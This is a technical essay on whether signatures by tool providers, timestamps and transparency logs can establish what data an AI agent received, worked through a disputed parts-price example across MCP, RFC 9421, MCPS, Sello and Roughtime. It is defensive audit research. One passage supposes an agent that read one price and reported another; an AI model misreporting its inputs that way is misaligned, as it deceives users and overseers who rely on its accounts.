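# Whether signatures by tool providers can establish what an AI system received

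## The path from a tool's server to a model, and who disputes it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Besides its training, the model usually relies on prices, search results or database records that the agent requests from outside servers. When an action turns out badly, the people harmed may disagree about what the server sent and what the model read. As one remedy, the server could attach a digital signature to each result, a value that only the server can produce and that anyone can check. How much this helps depends on which part of the path from server to model is in dispute.

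For example, a purchasing agent that needs 400 units of a part asks a supplier's price API (an interface through which one program requests data from another) for the unit price, then orders them at 12.40 euros each, or 4,960 euros in all. The supplier invoices the order at 21.40 euros each, or 8,560 euros. The operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, says the API returned 12.40, while the supplier says it returned 21.40. A typing error in a price table, a software fault on either side, a mistake by the model or a lie could explain the swapped digits, and the invoice would look the same in every case.

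The supplier here is the provider, meaning whoever runs the outside server that returns a result. The model host is the company that runs the model, and it may or may not be the operator.

### One price on its way to the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In the project's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server offers tools, and a host, which is an AI application, connects to each server through a separate client. The host and client are both part of the operator's software, which sends requests, receives results and assembles what the model reads.

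The model starts by writing out a tool call, which is just text naming a tool and its arguments. The operator's software intercepts that text and sends the server a request with an identifying number. The supplier's server looks up the price and serialises it, which means that it turns the values in its memory into a definite string of bytes. On the operator's version of events, and in the July 2026 format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page sets out, the reply could have looked like this:

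```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text",
        "text": "{\"quantity\": 400, \"unit_price_eur\": 12.40}" }
    ],
    "structuredContent": { "quantity": 400, "unit_price_eur": 12.40 },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The price appears twice because the specification recommends that a server returning structured data also return it as text, for older clients. Servers also differ in the notation they use. According to *MCP tool results*, a survey of what servers emit, the payment company Stripe's toolkit passes on its data as JSON text (the notation above), while a server for the design program Figma writes YAML by default. The same price can therefore be written as many different sequences of bytes, which complicates comparing two records of it.

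The bytes then cross an encrypted connection, normally TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. TLS keeps anyone between the two machines from reading the price or altering it unnoticed. This protection ends when the operator's machine decrypts the message. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), of December 2024, had no authentication or integrity check inside the message itself and relied on TLS for both. The July 2026 result format still shows no field for a signature, and no title on the MCP project's list of proposed changes concerns signing results.

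An MCP server can also run on the operator's own machine, as a small program that queries the supplier's API and repackages the answer. The operator then controls the program that writes the MCP message, and the supplier never sees the message.

Next, the operator's software parses the reply and places some version of it in the model input, the exact text or tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) given to the model at one step. Under the MCP specification, clients should validate results before passing them on and log tool use for audit. Otherwise, MCP covers only the exchange between client and server, so the application is free to shorten, reformat or merge the result before the model reads it.

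Finally, the model host runs the model on that input. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) formalize the loop in *VET Your Agent*. The model is a function, Core, that takes a transcript *h* and returns an output text *y* and a set of tool calls (*t*, *x*), where *t* names the tool and *x* is what the agent sends it. Software executes each call and appends the result *r* to the transcript, and the next step starts from the longer *h*. The transcript is the model's only input, and the model has no contact with the supplier's server, so whoever writes *h* decides what the model receives. Grigor and colleagues treat that party as their main adversary, which can swap the model, tamper with inputs, and fabricate or suppress outputs.

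### Four claims that sound like one

"The AI received 12.40" can mean any of these:

1. The provider sent these bytes in answer to this request.
2. The operator's software received them.
3. The model input contained them.
4. They were true: 12.40 really was the supplier's price for 400 units at that moment.

Some of these claims can easily be true while others are false. A connection can drop after the supplier's server has recorded its reply, so nobody receives the price it sent. The operator's software then tries again and may get a different result. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, any instance of a server can handle any call (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), so the second attempt may reach a machine with an older copy of the price table. An honest supplier who searches only one machine's records may then fail to find what another machine sent. The software may also receive both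 a single-unit price and a bulk price and pass on the wrong one, or the model may write 12.40 when its input contains 21.40. The first three claims can all be true while the fourth is false if the server correctly transmits a price that someone mistyped.

The supplier cares mostly about what it sent. If its server sent 21.40, anything that happened to the figure afterwards is someone else's responsibility. If it sent 12.40 by mistake, contract law, not cryptography, determines whether the mistake binds the supplier.

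In a dispute with the supplier, the operator needs the first claim. But an operator often runs the agent for a user, whose money the agent spends and who has no reason to accept a quarrel with the supplier as an excuse. The operator also has to show this user that its software received the supplier's price and passed it to the model unchanged. The user wants 3,600 euros back from someone and starts from the fourth claim, about what the parts cost.

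An outside investigator, such as a court's expert or a regulator asking why the agent behaved as it did, needs the third claim most. An agent that read 12.40 and then ordered did its job on bad information, but one that read 21.40, ordered, and reported 12.40 has a fault of its own that correcting the supplier's price table will not fix.

For most of this path, the available evidence is a log that one of the disputing parties wrote. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects to the usual practice of recording agents from inside the operator's systems, because the code that misbehaves may also write the record, and an operator with something to hide can rewrite the record before anyone else reads it. Figuera bases this argument on who controls the code and the record, and does not report how many operators have been caught rewriting records. Grigor and colleagues do cite cases in which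 developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

The same objection applies to the supplier's log, and both works are less helpful here. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and Grigor and colleagues assume that outside APIs behave as specified. Those assumptions are reasonable when the concern is a dishonest operator, but the price dispute involves only one service, run by the other party to the dispute.

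### What convinces an outsider

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length; SHA-256, a common one, yields 256 bits. Changing 12.40 to 21.40 in a record changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who stored a record's hash can therefore tell later whether the record has changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so it does not identify the record's author, and somebody must still have kept the original record to compare.

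A digital signature also identifies the author of a message. The supplier generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. To sign a message *m*, its server computes σ = Sign(private key, Hash(*m*)). Anyone can then use the public key to check σ against *m*, and the check fails if even one character of *m* has changed. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, put the probability that a false record passes such a check at no more than ε_sig + ε_hash, the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. Both are practically zero for standard schemes if the private key has stayed secret.

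This gives a signature non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot credibly deny to a third party having signed the message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a signature proves that the holder of the key signed, but not that a human intended the particular effect. The warning is about people who approve an agent's actions, but it also applies to the supplier, since a valid signature over 12.40 does not show that anyone at the company meant to charge that price.

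A shared-key authentication code resembles a signature, but it lets only the recipient verify who sent a message, not prove it to others. Both parties hold the same secret key. The sender uses it to compute a short tag over the message, usually with HMAC, and the recipient recomputes the tag to check it. An operator that receives a price with a valid tag can be confident that it came from the supplier, because the operator knows that it did not make the tag itself. A judge does not know this, since either party could have produced a valid tag over either price. TLS has the same weakness as evidence, because both ends of the connection hold the keys that protect the data.

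This rules out several mechanisms that might seem to settle the price dispute. Maloyan and Namiot propose an MCP extension that protects messages with HMAC, which helps a client reject altered messages but gives the operator no evidence to show a court. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) has the agent's own software issue a receipt for each tool call, with hashes of the input and raw output under an HMAC key that the model cannot reach. The receipt exposes a model that invents a tool call, but the operator can still forge receipts because its software holds the key.

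The word "signature" does not always mean that outsiders can verify a text's origin. Anthropic's API attaches a signature to its models' reasoning so that the API can recognise the text when a client sends it back. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes marks of this kind as checks for the platform's own use, which third parties cannot rely on to establish where a text came from.

Shared keys can support non-repudiation if the disputing parties do not hold them. The part of the international standard that covers this method, ISO/IEC (2010), relies on a trusted third party, usually one that is online during the exchange. In *Multi-Party Non-Repudiation*, Onieva, Zhou and Lopez (2008) explain that only the third party knows the key, and that it both makes the evidence and checks it on request. Everyone then has to trust that party completely, which is one reason Onieva and colleagues expect users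 to prefer signatures.

Neither a signature nor a tag proves when a message was created, because the signer can write any date into it. A trusted timestamp provides that evidence. The holder of a record sends its hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If the supplier raised its price from 12.40 to 21.40 at noon, a timestamp of 11:58 on a signed result would prove that the result existed before the increase, though it could be older than 11:58.

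A transparency log is a public list whose keeper can add entries but cannot remove or change any without detection. The keeper hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. Outside witnesses sign the root at intervals. If the keeper later alters an entry, the root changes and no longer matches the one the witnesses signed. In Figuera's design, the called service signs a record of each call, containing hashes of the input and the output, and publishes it in such a log. Figuera uses the time the log received a record to decide whether the record predates the loss of a signing key, because a service can backdate its own clock but not the log's. A record in the log can still contain false information, such as a wrong price. Proof that an entry is in the log also does not show that a search returned every matching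 entry. If twenty entries match and the keeper returns only ten, those ten still pass every check.

### Proof of origin and proof of receipt

Researchers on non-repudiation studied disputes over messages long before language models called tools. Onieva and colleagues list the typical disputes when A sends a message to B: A claims to have sent it and B denies receiving it, B claims to have received it from A and A denies sending it, or they disagree about whether it arrived before a deadline. The recipient keeps evidence of origin, signed by the sender, to answer a false denial of sending, and the sender keeps evidence of receipt, signed by the recipient, to answer a false denial of receipt. *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002) assigns the two kinds of evidence in the same way.

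A provider's signature on a tool result is evidence only of the result's origin, so it is strong evidence against the provider but weak evidence in the provider's favour. If the operator can produce a result for this request that contains 12.40 and carries the supplier's valid signature, the supplier cannot credibly deny issuing it. But if the supplier produces a signed result containing 21.40, that does not show that the operator ever received it, because the supplier holds the private key and could have made the document after the dispute began.

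To prove that 21.40 reached the operator, the supplier needs an acknowledgement signed with the operator's key. Onieva and colleagues explain that when the two sides do not trust each other, a sender cannot be sure that the recipient will acknowledge what has arrived. An operator that receives an unwelcome price can withhold the acknowledgement. Protocols for fair exchange usually bring in a trusted third party so that neither side ends up with evidence that the other lacks.

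A tool call consists of two messages, a request and a response. Figuera calls the records in his design "receiver-attested" because the service that signs them receives the agent's request. Such a record is evidence that the request was received. But the service is the sender of the price that comes back, so its signature over the hash of the output is evidence of origin.

ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020) divides the field more finely. It treats origin, delivery, submission and transport as specific services and mentions four more, including separate ones for receipt and knowledge. The distinction between receipt and knowledge fits the agent's case well. An acknowledgement from the operator would show that its software had received the supplier's price. But the model has no key with which to sign an acknowledgement, so even a complete exchange of signatures between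 supplier and operator would not show that the price reached the model's input.

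## What a provider's signature has to cover

A supplier's signature has to cover every fact that may matter in a later dispute. If the supplier signs only the text `{"unit_price_eur": 12.40}`, a valid signature shows that someone used the supplier's key on that text, but not what the price was for or when the supplier quoted it. A dishonest operator could then lie about both.

### From a signed price to a signed answer

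A signature shows only which key signed a text. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an operator could sign 12.40 itself and claim that the key is the supplier's. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, warns that a verifier who never checks whose key it is has only confirmed that an adversary's records agree with each other. The signed result should name the key, and the judge needs a source other than the operator that links this key to the supplier. The signature should also cover the server's address, because if the supplier uses the same key on a test server with made-up prices, a signed test price could pass for a live one.

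Suppose the supplier charges 12.40 euros per unit for 1,000 units and 21.40 euros per unit for 400. The operator asks for both prices and receives two signed replies. It orders 400 units, then presents the reply about 1,000 as the answer about 400. To prevent this, the supplier can hash each request and sign the hash together with the price. Anyone can then hash the request that the operator presents and compare the result with the signed hash. The hash of a request for 400 units will not match the one signed with the price for 1,000.

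The supplier's reply in the original example repeats the quantity, which prevents this swap even without a request hash. But the reply does not identify the part, so the operator could still present the price of a cheaper one. A request hash covers everything that influenced the price in 32 bytes. Without it, the reply would have to repeat all of that information, perhaps including the customer's account and a discount code.

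An operator that asks the same question every morning can also replay an old reply. If the price was 12.40 yesterday and is 21.40 today, the operator can reuse yesterday's signed reply because it matches today's request exactly. Including the time in the signed reply exposes the replay, because the operator cannot change the supplier's time without breaking the signature.

The supplier can still write a false date. The operator can guard against this with a nonce, a random value used in only one request. A reply whose signature covers the nonce cannot be older than the nonce. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), an experimental protocol for asking servers the time, uses nonces in this way. The client includes 32 random bytes in its request, and the server signs a value that depends on the hash of the whole request. The client therefore knows that the server made its reply after the request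 arrived.

A nonce covered by the provider's signature can convince the operator that a reply is recent, because the operator knows when it generated the nonce. It can't convince an outsider, because a dishonest operator can keep yesterday's nonce and reply and claim that both are from today. To give outsiders evidence, the nonce must depend on something nobody could have known earlier, such as this morning's root from a transparency log. The provider must then have signed the reply after the log published that root. A trusted timestamp on the reply gives the latest time the provider could have signed it. Together, the root and the timestamp limit when the reply could have been signed, without relying on either party's clock.

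The signature also has to cover the whole result. If the supplier signed the number but not the currency, the operator could change 12.40 dollars to 12.40 euros. The supplier can sign a hash of the result instead of the result itself, and nobody can normally work out the result from the hash.

Short results are an exception because people can guess them. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) points out that anyone with a candidate value can test it against the hash. There are only 10,000 possible prices below 100 euros, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. This is bad for a supplier that wants to keep its prices private, but it is useful in the price dispute, because an investigator who has only the signed hash can hash the reply with 12.40 and the reply with 21.40 and see which one matches.

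### The same price in different bytes

The investigator's test works only with the exact bytes that the supplier hashed, and programs can write the same JSON data in different ways. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft that adds signatures to MCP messages, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. An operator's software may also parse the supplier's reply, store the values in a database and later write out 12.4 where the supplier wrote 12.40. The signature check then fails, so the supplier can deny a price that it signed.

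The operator can avoid this by keeping the bytes exactly as they arrived. Sahu's format, which links log records by their hashes, hashes each record as transmitted so that verifying the links does not require agreement on how to write JSON.

Alternatively, both sides can agree on a canonical form, which allows only one way to write each JSON value. MCPS uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts field names, removes spaces between elements and drops trailing zeros from numbers, so 12.40 becomes 12.4. But JCS does not change digits inside a text string, and the MCP reply in the price example contains the price both as a number and inside a string. The string would still contain 12.40 in canonical form, so an operator that kept only the structured data could not reliably reconstruct the message that the supplier signed.

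Canonical forms also leave room for mistakes. In xkumakichi's format, a program hashes a text result as its raw characters, so "hello" is five bytes. A program that wrongly included JSON's quotation marks would hash seven bytes and get an unrelated value. Storage software that standardises accented letters can also make a genuine signature fail. Sahu warns of the opposite error, in which a lenient verifier accepts two different records as equivalent, and advises writing quantities as text or as whole numbers in a smaller unit, such as 1240 cents, which has no trailing zero to lose.

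### Errors, empty answers and silence

Suppose the operator received a price of 21.40 but claims that the supplier's server returned an error and that the agent therefore used an old price of 12.40. If the supplier signs only successful results, nobody can tell a real error message from one that the operator wrote later. An operator that did receive an error cannot prove it either.

Providers can solve this by signing errors, and some designs already provide for it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for signing web messages, includes an example in which a server signs a reply with the status code 503, which means that the service is unavailable. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the called service signs a receipt for each call, and the receipt includes a status of success, error or denied.

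If an agent searches for suppliers with 400 units in stock and finds none, it may reasonably act on that result, but it can't learn anything about stock from a failed search. In xkumakichi's format, a call with no output gets the hash of an empty string, and so does a call that returns an empty text or JSON's "null". The hash alone therefore can't distinguish a failed call from a successful one that returned nothing. The signature also covers a separate success field, which makes this distinction.

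Roughtime has no error replies. Ladd and Dansarie attribute this to experience with the older Network Time Protocol, where attackers on the network path could use unauthenticated error messages to make a client abandon a server or its secure settings. A Roughtime server ignores a faulty request, and the client can turn to another server, but a purchasing agent that needs one supplier's price cannot get it from another supplier.

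A signature cannot cover a reply that never arrived. If the operator claims that its request timed out, the provider can dispute that claim only with its own records, unless a third party observed the connection or the operator acknowledged the reply.

### Tying a reply to its request

Under RFC 9421, the signer chooses which parts of a web message to sign and writes each part on its own line in a text called the signature base. The last line lists the chosen parts along with details such as the time and the key's name. The signer then signs this text. When a server signs a reply, it can also include parts of the request and mark them with the flag `req`. For the price query, the signature base could look like this:

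```
"@status": 200
"content-digest": sha-256=:HASH-OF-REPLY-BODY:
"@authority";req: api.supplier.example
"@method";req: POST
"@path";req: /mcp
"content-digest";req: sha-256=:HASH-OF-REQUEST-BODY:
"@signature-params": ("@status" "content-digest" "@authority";req
  "@method";req "@path";req "content-digest";req)
  ;created=1790855880;keyid="supplier-key-1"
```

The fourth and fifth lines identify the kind of request and the path on the server. The `created` value is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 11:58 UTC on 1 October 2026. The signature covers each message body only through its `content-digest`, a hash in the message's header, so a verifier must also hash the body and compare the result with that digest. Otherwise, an operator could replace the body undetected by leaving the signed header unchanged.

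This signature base would stop the swap between 1,000 and 400 units, but the standard does not require a server to cover all these parts. In the IETF's example, the server leaves out the query, the part of a web address after the question mark, because the imaginary application does not need it. If a supplier's programmer copied that example but put the quantity in the query, as in `?quantity=400`, the signature would not cover the quantity. The operator could then change 1,000 to 400 in its copy of the request, and the signature would still verify.

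A similar gap exists if the quantity is in the request's body, where MCP puts a tool's arguments. Under this standard, the server's signature can cover the body only if the client sent a `content-digest` with its request. The operator's software writes the request, so the operator controls whether the supplier can tie its answer to those arguments. A supplier can address this by rejecting requests that lack the digest.

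The operator also has to keep its request, since the reply does not repeat the signed parts. If a machine alters the request on its way to the server, the server may sign the altered version. The operator's copy will then fail the check even though neither party lied.

An earlier draft of RFC 9421 had a more serious flaw. In its example, the server signed the client's signature on the request but not the request's contents. Jackson (2023), in *Request-Response Binding Issues in httpbis-message-signatures-15*, called this a cryptographic mistake, because the security definitions of common signature schemes do not cover a signer who chooses a key maliciously. With certain deliberately weak keys, the same signature is valid for any message. An operator could register such a key, ask a supplier about 1,000 units, keep the signed reply, and later change the request to ask about 400. Both signatures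 would still verify.

Jackson worked from the text of the draft and did not test the attack on real software. The final standard recommends against signing another party's signature. It also advises servers that answer a signed request to sign every part of the request that the client signed. Heenan records in *Issue with http sig request/response binding* that the mistake had already spread to FAPI 2, a security profile for banking interfaces, which required servers to link a reply to its request through the request's signature. In the discussion, Justin Richer proposed signing all the required parts of the request instead.

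MCPS works on the MCP message itself, so it does not depend on how the message travels. The sender puts the message into canonical form and hashes it. It then signs the hash together with a nonce of 16 random bytes, the time, and the identifier of its "passport", a credential that contains its public key. The rules apply to every message between two MCPS-aware programs, which would include errors, although the draft's sample error message has no signature field.

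The hash covers the supplier's whole reply, but only the JSON-RPC id, a number the client assigns, links that reply to a request. The signing steps don't add a hash of the request, and the nonce doesn't identify the request either, because the sender of the reply chooses it. The draft's examples use the ids 1, 2 and 3. An operator could send a query about 1,000 units as request 2 in one session and a query about 400 units as request 2 in another, then present the first reply as the answer to the second query.

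The operator's software also signs its requests under MCPS, so the supplier could produce the signed request for 1,000 units if it had kept it. But the operator could admit to sending both requests and still dispute which reply answered which request. The signed times would help, since a reply usually follows its request within seconds, but they would not resolve the dispute if the operator had sent both requests at nearly the same moment. An optional field that ties a signature to one TLS session would identify the connection but not the request. If the supplier also signed the request's message hash, which its software already has to compute to check the request, the signature would show which request the reply answered.

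MCPS protects against replay by having the recipient reject any message that reuses a nonce or is older than a limit, five minutes by default plus a minute for inaccurate clocks. This stops an attacker from sending the operator an old price, but the operator can still show an old price to a judge, because the operator is the recipient and keeps the list of nonces. The judge therefore has to rely on the supplier's signed time.

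Sharif defines five levels of trust for passports to establish who owns a key. A self-signed passport always has the lowest level. Only the fourth and fifth levels require an outside authority to have checked that the holder controls the server's address, for example by having the holder place a code in the address's public records. A price dispute calls for a passport of at least the fourth level, because a valid signature would not bind the supplier if the key's owner were unknown.

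### A receipt that bypasses the operator

With RFC 9421 and MCPS, the supplier sends its signature to the operator, who can delete it if it is unwelcome. In Sello, the service also sends a signed receipt to a public log, where the agent's owner can find it. The owner is whoever the agent acts for, so in the price dispute it is the user.

The agent presents an authorization token with each call. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the issuer's signature on the token prevents the operator from substituting another key. After handling the call, the service creates a record with six required fields: an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the hash of the input, the hash of the output, the status and the time. It encrypts the record so that only the owner can read it, signs the encrypted record and submits this receipt to the log. Each receipt is labelled with the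 token's hash, so the owner can later find the receipts in the log, check their signatures and decrypt them.

This lets the user check the operator's account. If the operator says the supplier returned 12.40, the user can hash that version of the reply and compare it with the receipt. A judge could do the same, but only with the owner's help, because the service signs the record in encrypted form. Figuera suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator's key as well but has not built this. An owner who loses the decryption key loses access to all past receipts.

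The input hash prevents the swap between 1,000 and 400 units. The record has no field for a nonce from the requester, though the service would hash a nonce inside the request along with the rest of it. Without a nonce, the supplier could take the record of a real call, sign it again and publish it as evidence of a second call that never happened. Figuera proposes that the owner treat receipts as one event if they have the same key, token, action type, input hash, output hash and time to the second. A supplier could evade this rule by writing a different time into the copy, and two genuine identical calls within one second would count as one. A fresh nonce that the operator signed in each request would distinguish real repeat calls from copied records, because the supplier could not forge the second request.

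Figuera tested the receipts on one Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log inside the same program. Each signed and encrypted receipt took up 467 bytes whatever the size of the result, because it contains only hashes. In runs of 1,000 receipts, creating one took a median of 0.454 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.281. Figuera estimates that an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time.

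These figures don't include network time or the delay of a real log. Figuera proposes that the service answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. That keeps the agent fast, but the agent may then place an order before the receipt is in the log. If the service crashes before submitting the receipt, it may never be logged.

A busy provider could reduce the work further by signing many replies at once, as Roughtime servers can. Such a server combines the hashes of all the waiting requests into a hash tree, as a transparency log does with its entries, and signs only the root. Each client receives the hashes that connect its own request to the root. A batch of 1,024 requests therefore needs only one signature, and each client receives ten hashes. Roughtime clients in one batch all receive the same answer, but tool results can differ, so a tool provider would have to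 put hashes of the results into the tree as well.

### When the provider's signature is optional

In other designs, such as xkumakichi's format, the provider's signature is optional. The agent that made the call signs the record, and the "caller" that delegated the task can add a second signature. In the price dispute, the operator would sign a record with the hash of a reply containing 12.40, and the user might sign it too, but neither signature would be evidence against the supplier.

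xkumakichi is careful about what the second signature adds. It binds the caller to the record, but does not show that the caller saw the result or checked it. If the same company controls both keys, the two signatures do not come from two independent observers, and even separate parties can agree to sign a false record.

Making the second signature optional creates another problem, because a verifier in this format checks that signature only if it is present. Suppose a similar format let the supplier be the optional co-signer, and both parties signed a record of the result 21.40. The operator could replace the result hash with the hash for 12.40, sign the new record with its own key and delete the supplier's signature. The altered record would pass every check. xkumakichi calls it a security mistake to treat records with one and two signatures alike, but leaves how differently to weigh them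 up to each deployment. The supplier and operator would do better to agree in advance that a record without the supplier's signature is no evidence of what the supplier sent.

Figuera describes MCP software called Signet that is closer to this arrangement. Its MCP server can sign receipts for its responses with its own key. However, his comparison of systems lists Signet as having no signatures by the called service, and he doesn't explain why. The reason may depend partly on where the MCP server runs. If it runs on the operator's machine, its signature is the operator's, even if the key is in someone else's name.

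### Choosing among genuine results

Even if every signed result is complete and correct, the operator can choose which one to show. Suppose its agent asks for a price ten times within an hour, retrying when connections drop. The supplier's machines have different copies of the price table, so seven replies contain 21.40 and three contain 12.40. The agent orders after reading 21.40, and the operator later presents one of the three replies with 12.40. That reply has the right request hash, a recent time and a valid signature.

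The provider could number its results. If the operator presents result 4, an investigator knows that three results came before it and can ask for them, but cannot tell whether any came after it. To show how many results it sent, the provider has to sign a total at the end of the session, for example ten. If each result also contains the hash of the previous one, the provider can include the hash of the tenth result in the signed total, which fixes the contents of all ten.

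Sahu describes the same remedy for logs on the operator's side. If someone removes the last few records from a hash chain, the shorter chain still passes every check. To detect this, a verifier needs at least a signed statement, stored outside the log, that gives the chain's identity, the number of records and the hash of the last one. Sahu's format does not require this statement, because some of its intended users cannot reach an outside party.

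Numbering is difficult for a tool provider. Successive calls may reach different instances of an MCP server, so the instances would have to share a counter. The operator could also open several sessions and present only the one with the results it wants. Counting per customer would prevent this better than counting per session, provided the customer cannot open another account. The signed total also has to reach someone other than the operator, who could otherwise withhold it.

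Sello makes selection harder, since the service publishes a receipt for each of the ten calls and the user can look for them all. But the search may not return them all. A log keeper may hold entries back, and Figuera also gives two innocent causes. First, a log may contain a receipt that its search index does not cover. For example, Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not support searches by Sello's token label without extra infrastructure. Second, the owner may search one log while the service published in another.

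Figuera offers three ways to close this gap. The log's keeper could sign a statement that an answer contains every matching entry up to a given size of the log. The owner could download the whole log and search it locally, which takes a lot of resources but does not rely on the keeper to answer searches honestly. Or services could submit each receipt to several logs, so that no single dishonest keeper could hide it. The first version of Sello includes none of these, and Figuera advises anyone who needs receipts as regulatory evidence to add one. None of the three methods would reveal a call for which the service never issued a receipt, or something the agent did without calling a participating service.

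A complete set would show that the supplier sent both prices, but not which reply the agent relied on. The operator could identify that reply by including its hash in the order. The supplier could then reject an order that cited an outdated price before shipping anything.

### Answers that contradict each other

A supplier that sends different prices to the same customer may also be contradicting itself. Roughtime is a precedent for proving that signed answers contradict each other. A client asks server A for the time, then uses A's signed reply to make the nonce for its request to server B. B's signature depends on that nonce, so B must have answered after A. Suppose A's reply gives the time as 12:00:00 and B's gives 11:50:00, each with a stated margin of error of three seconds. At least one of them must be wrong, and anyone with the full exchange and the public keys can verify this.

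Malhotra's early draft of the protocol also covers the opposite case, in which B's time is suspiciously late. The client queries A again with a nonce made from B's reply. If A's second reply has an earlier time than B's, the client has proof of a contradiction, because A must have answered after B. With two servers, the client can prove that something is wrong but not which server is at fault. With six or more independent servers, several will have signed times that contradict the faulty server's.

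Ladd and Dansarie define a format for reporting such contradictions but leave open who should judge the reports and withdraw trust from a server. They suggest that one simple option is an online forum where people review the evidence.

The same kind of chain could help with the ten price queries. If the supplier required each request to include the hash of its previous reply to that customer, the replies would have a provable order. The operator could not drop one from the middle without leaving a gap, but could still hide the most recent replies. The supplier would also still have to store its last reply to each customer to enforce the rule.

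Contradictions between prices are harder to prove than contradictions between clocks. Time servers all report the same quantity, which only increases, but a supplier may change its price at any moment. Signed prices of 12.40 at 11:58 and 21.40 at 12:01 are therefore compatible. They would conflict if the supplier had also promised in the first reply to hold the price until 18:00 for any order of 400 units. The expiry time in RFC 9421 is not such a promise, because it limits only how long the signer vouches for the signature. The supplier would have to put the promise in the body of the reply. An operator that kept both replies could then show that the supplier had quoted a higher price while its earlier offer was still valid.

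## Whether a signature survives a later challenge

Suppose the supplier did sign a reply giving a price of 12.40, and the signature covers the request, the time and the whole result. The operator shows the reply to a judge, and the signature verifies. The supplier can no longer claim that someone changed the price after signing. It can still claim that the reply was signed by a thief, a contractor, or a program that was never meant to sign anything.

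### Stolen keys

Such claims have long been made about email. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) so that other servers can filter out spam with a false sender. Robert Graham, a security researcher, argued on his blog Errata Security (2020) that if a six-year-old message has a valid Gmail signature, either the message is genuine or someone broke into Gmail and stole the signing key. He considered theft extremely unlikely, partly because anyone able to break into Google could do far more important things with that access. The argument is weaker for a parts supplier, whose key may be stored in a settings file on an ordinary web server.

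An attacker can sometimes forge a signature without stealing the key, by cracking a key that is too short. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2020) that Google and several other companies were signing email with 512-bit keys in 2012. The researcher Zachary Harris showed that he could crack such a key within hours on rented computers, and he forged messages from Google's founders. Google then moved to longer keys. But someone who finds an old message with a short-key signature today can't tell from the signature whether it is original or a recent forgery.

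A judge should not simply accept a supplier's report of a theft either. A supplier that regrets a price has a reason to report a lost key, and could even leak the key on purpose to make the report true. The report is more credible if the supplier revoked the key promptly and warned its other customers, as it would if it feared forged prices.

Sharif's MCPS draft lists a compromised key among the threats it does not defend against, and leaves protecting the key to its holder. For the highest trust level, it recommends a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but does not release the key. An intruder on the supplier's server could still use the device to sign false prices, but only during the break-in.

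### A key revoked on 10 March

Revoking a key means publishing a notice that nobody should trust it any more. Suppose the supplier revokes its key on 10 March because someone has copied it. The operator then produces a signed reply, dated 8 March, that gives the price as 12.40.

The date on the reply doesn't prove that it was signed before the revocation, because whoever signed the reply also wrote the date. A thief who has the key can forge a reply on 12 March and date it 8 March, and nothing in the signature distinguishes this forgery from a reply that the supplier signed on 8 March. A judge who relied on the date would therefore be assuming that the thief didn't sign the reply, which is the point in dispute.

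The judge needs a timestamp from a clock the key's holder does not control. If a time-stamping authority stamped the reply's hash on 8 March, or a transparency log recorded it that day, the signature existed before the revocation. A thief who starts forging signatures on 12 March cannot obtain a timestamp for 8 March.

In Figuera's Sello protocol, a registry lists a time, `revoked_at`, for each revoked key. The user rejects a receipt if it entered the log at that time or later, whatever date the receipt itself contains. Receipts logged earlier remain valid, so a supplier can replace its keys regularly without voiding all its past receipts.

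Now suppose that the thief copied the key on 6 March, four days before the supplier noticed. The rule gives these results for receipts that are all dated before the revocation:

| Log entered the receipt | Verdict | What may have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 March | Accept | The supplier signed it, since nobody else had the key |
| 8 March | Accept | The supplier signed it, or the thief did |
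| 12 March | Reject | The thief signed it, or the supplier signed it earlier and the log received it late |
| Never | None | Any of the above |

Figuera acknowledges the problem with the 8 March receipt. His rule limits the damage to receipts logged in the four days between the theft and the revocation, but cryptography cannot distinguish the thief's receipts from the supplier's during that period. He sees no better solution short of a new key for every call.

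The supplier could backdate `revoked_at` to 6 March, but this would exclude every genuine receipt from the same days along with the thief's. It would also let a dishonest supplier disown a price it had quoted on 8 March by announcing on 10 March that the theft had happened on 7 March. A registry should therefore record when the supplier published the revocation, separately from when the supplier says the theft took place. The judge can then see for which days the revocation depends on the supplier's claim.

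Numbering the replies would make forgeries slightly easier to detect. If the log already holds the supplier's own reply number 317, a forged reply with the same number would conflict with it. If a thief picked a number the supplier had not yet used, the conflict would appear only when the supplier reached that number. The judge could then tell from the log which reply came first, but not which was genuine.

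Rejecting the receipt of 12 March can harm an honest operator, because the receipt may be genuine. If a Sello service signs a reply on 9 March, crashes, and submits the receipt only on 12 March, the user still has to reject it. The operator can protect itself by sending the hash of each signed reply to a time-stamping authority as soon as the reply arrives. This takes one small request and doesn't rely on the supplier to submit receipts promptly.

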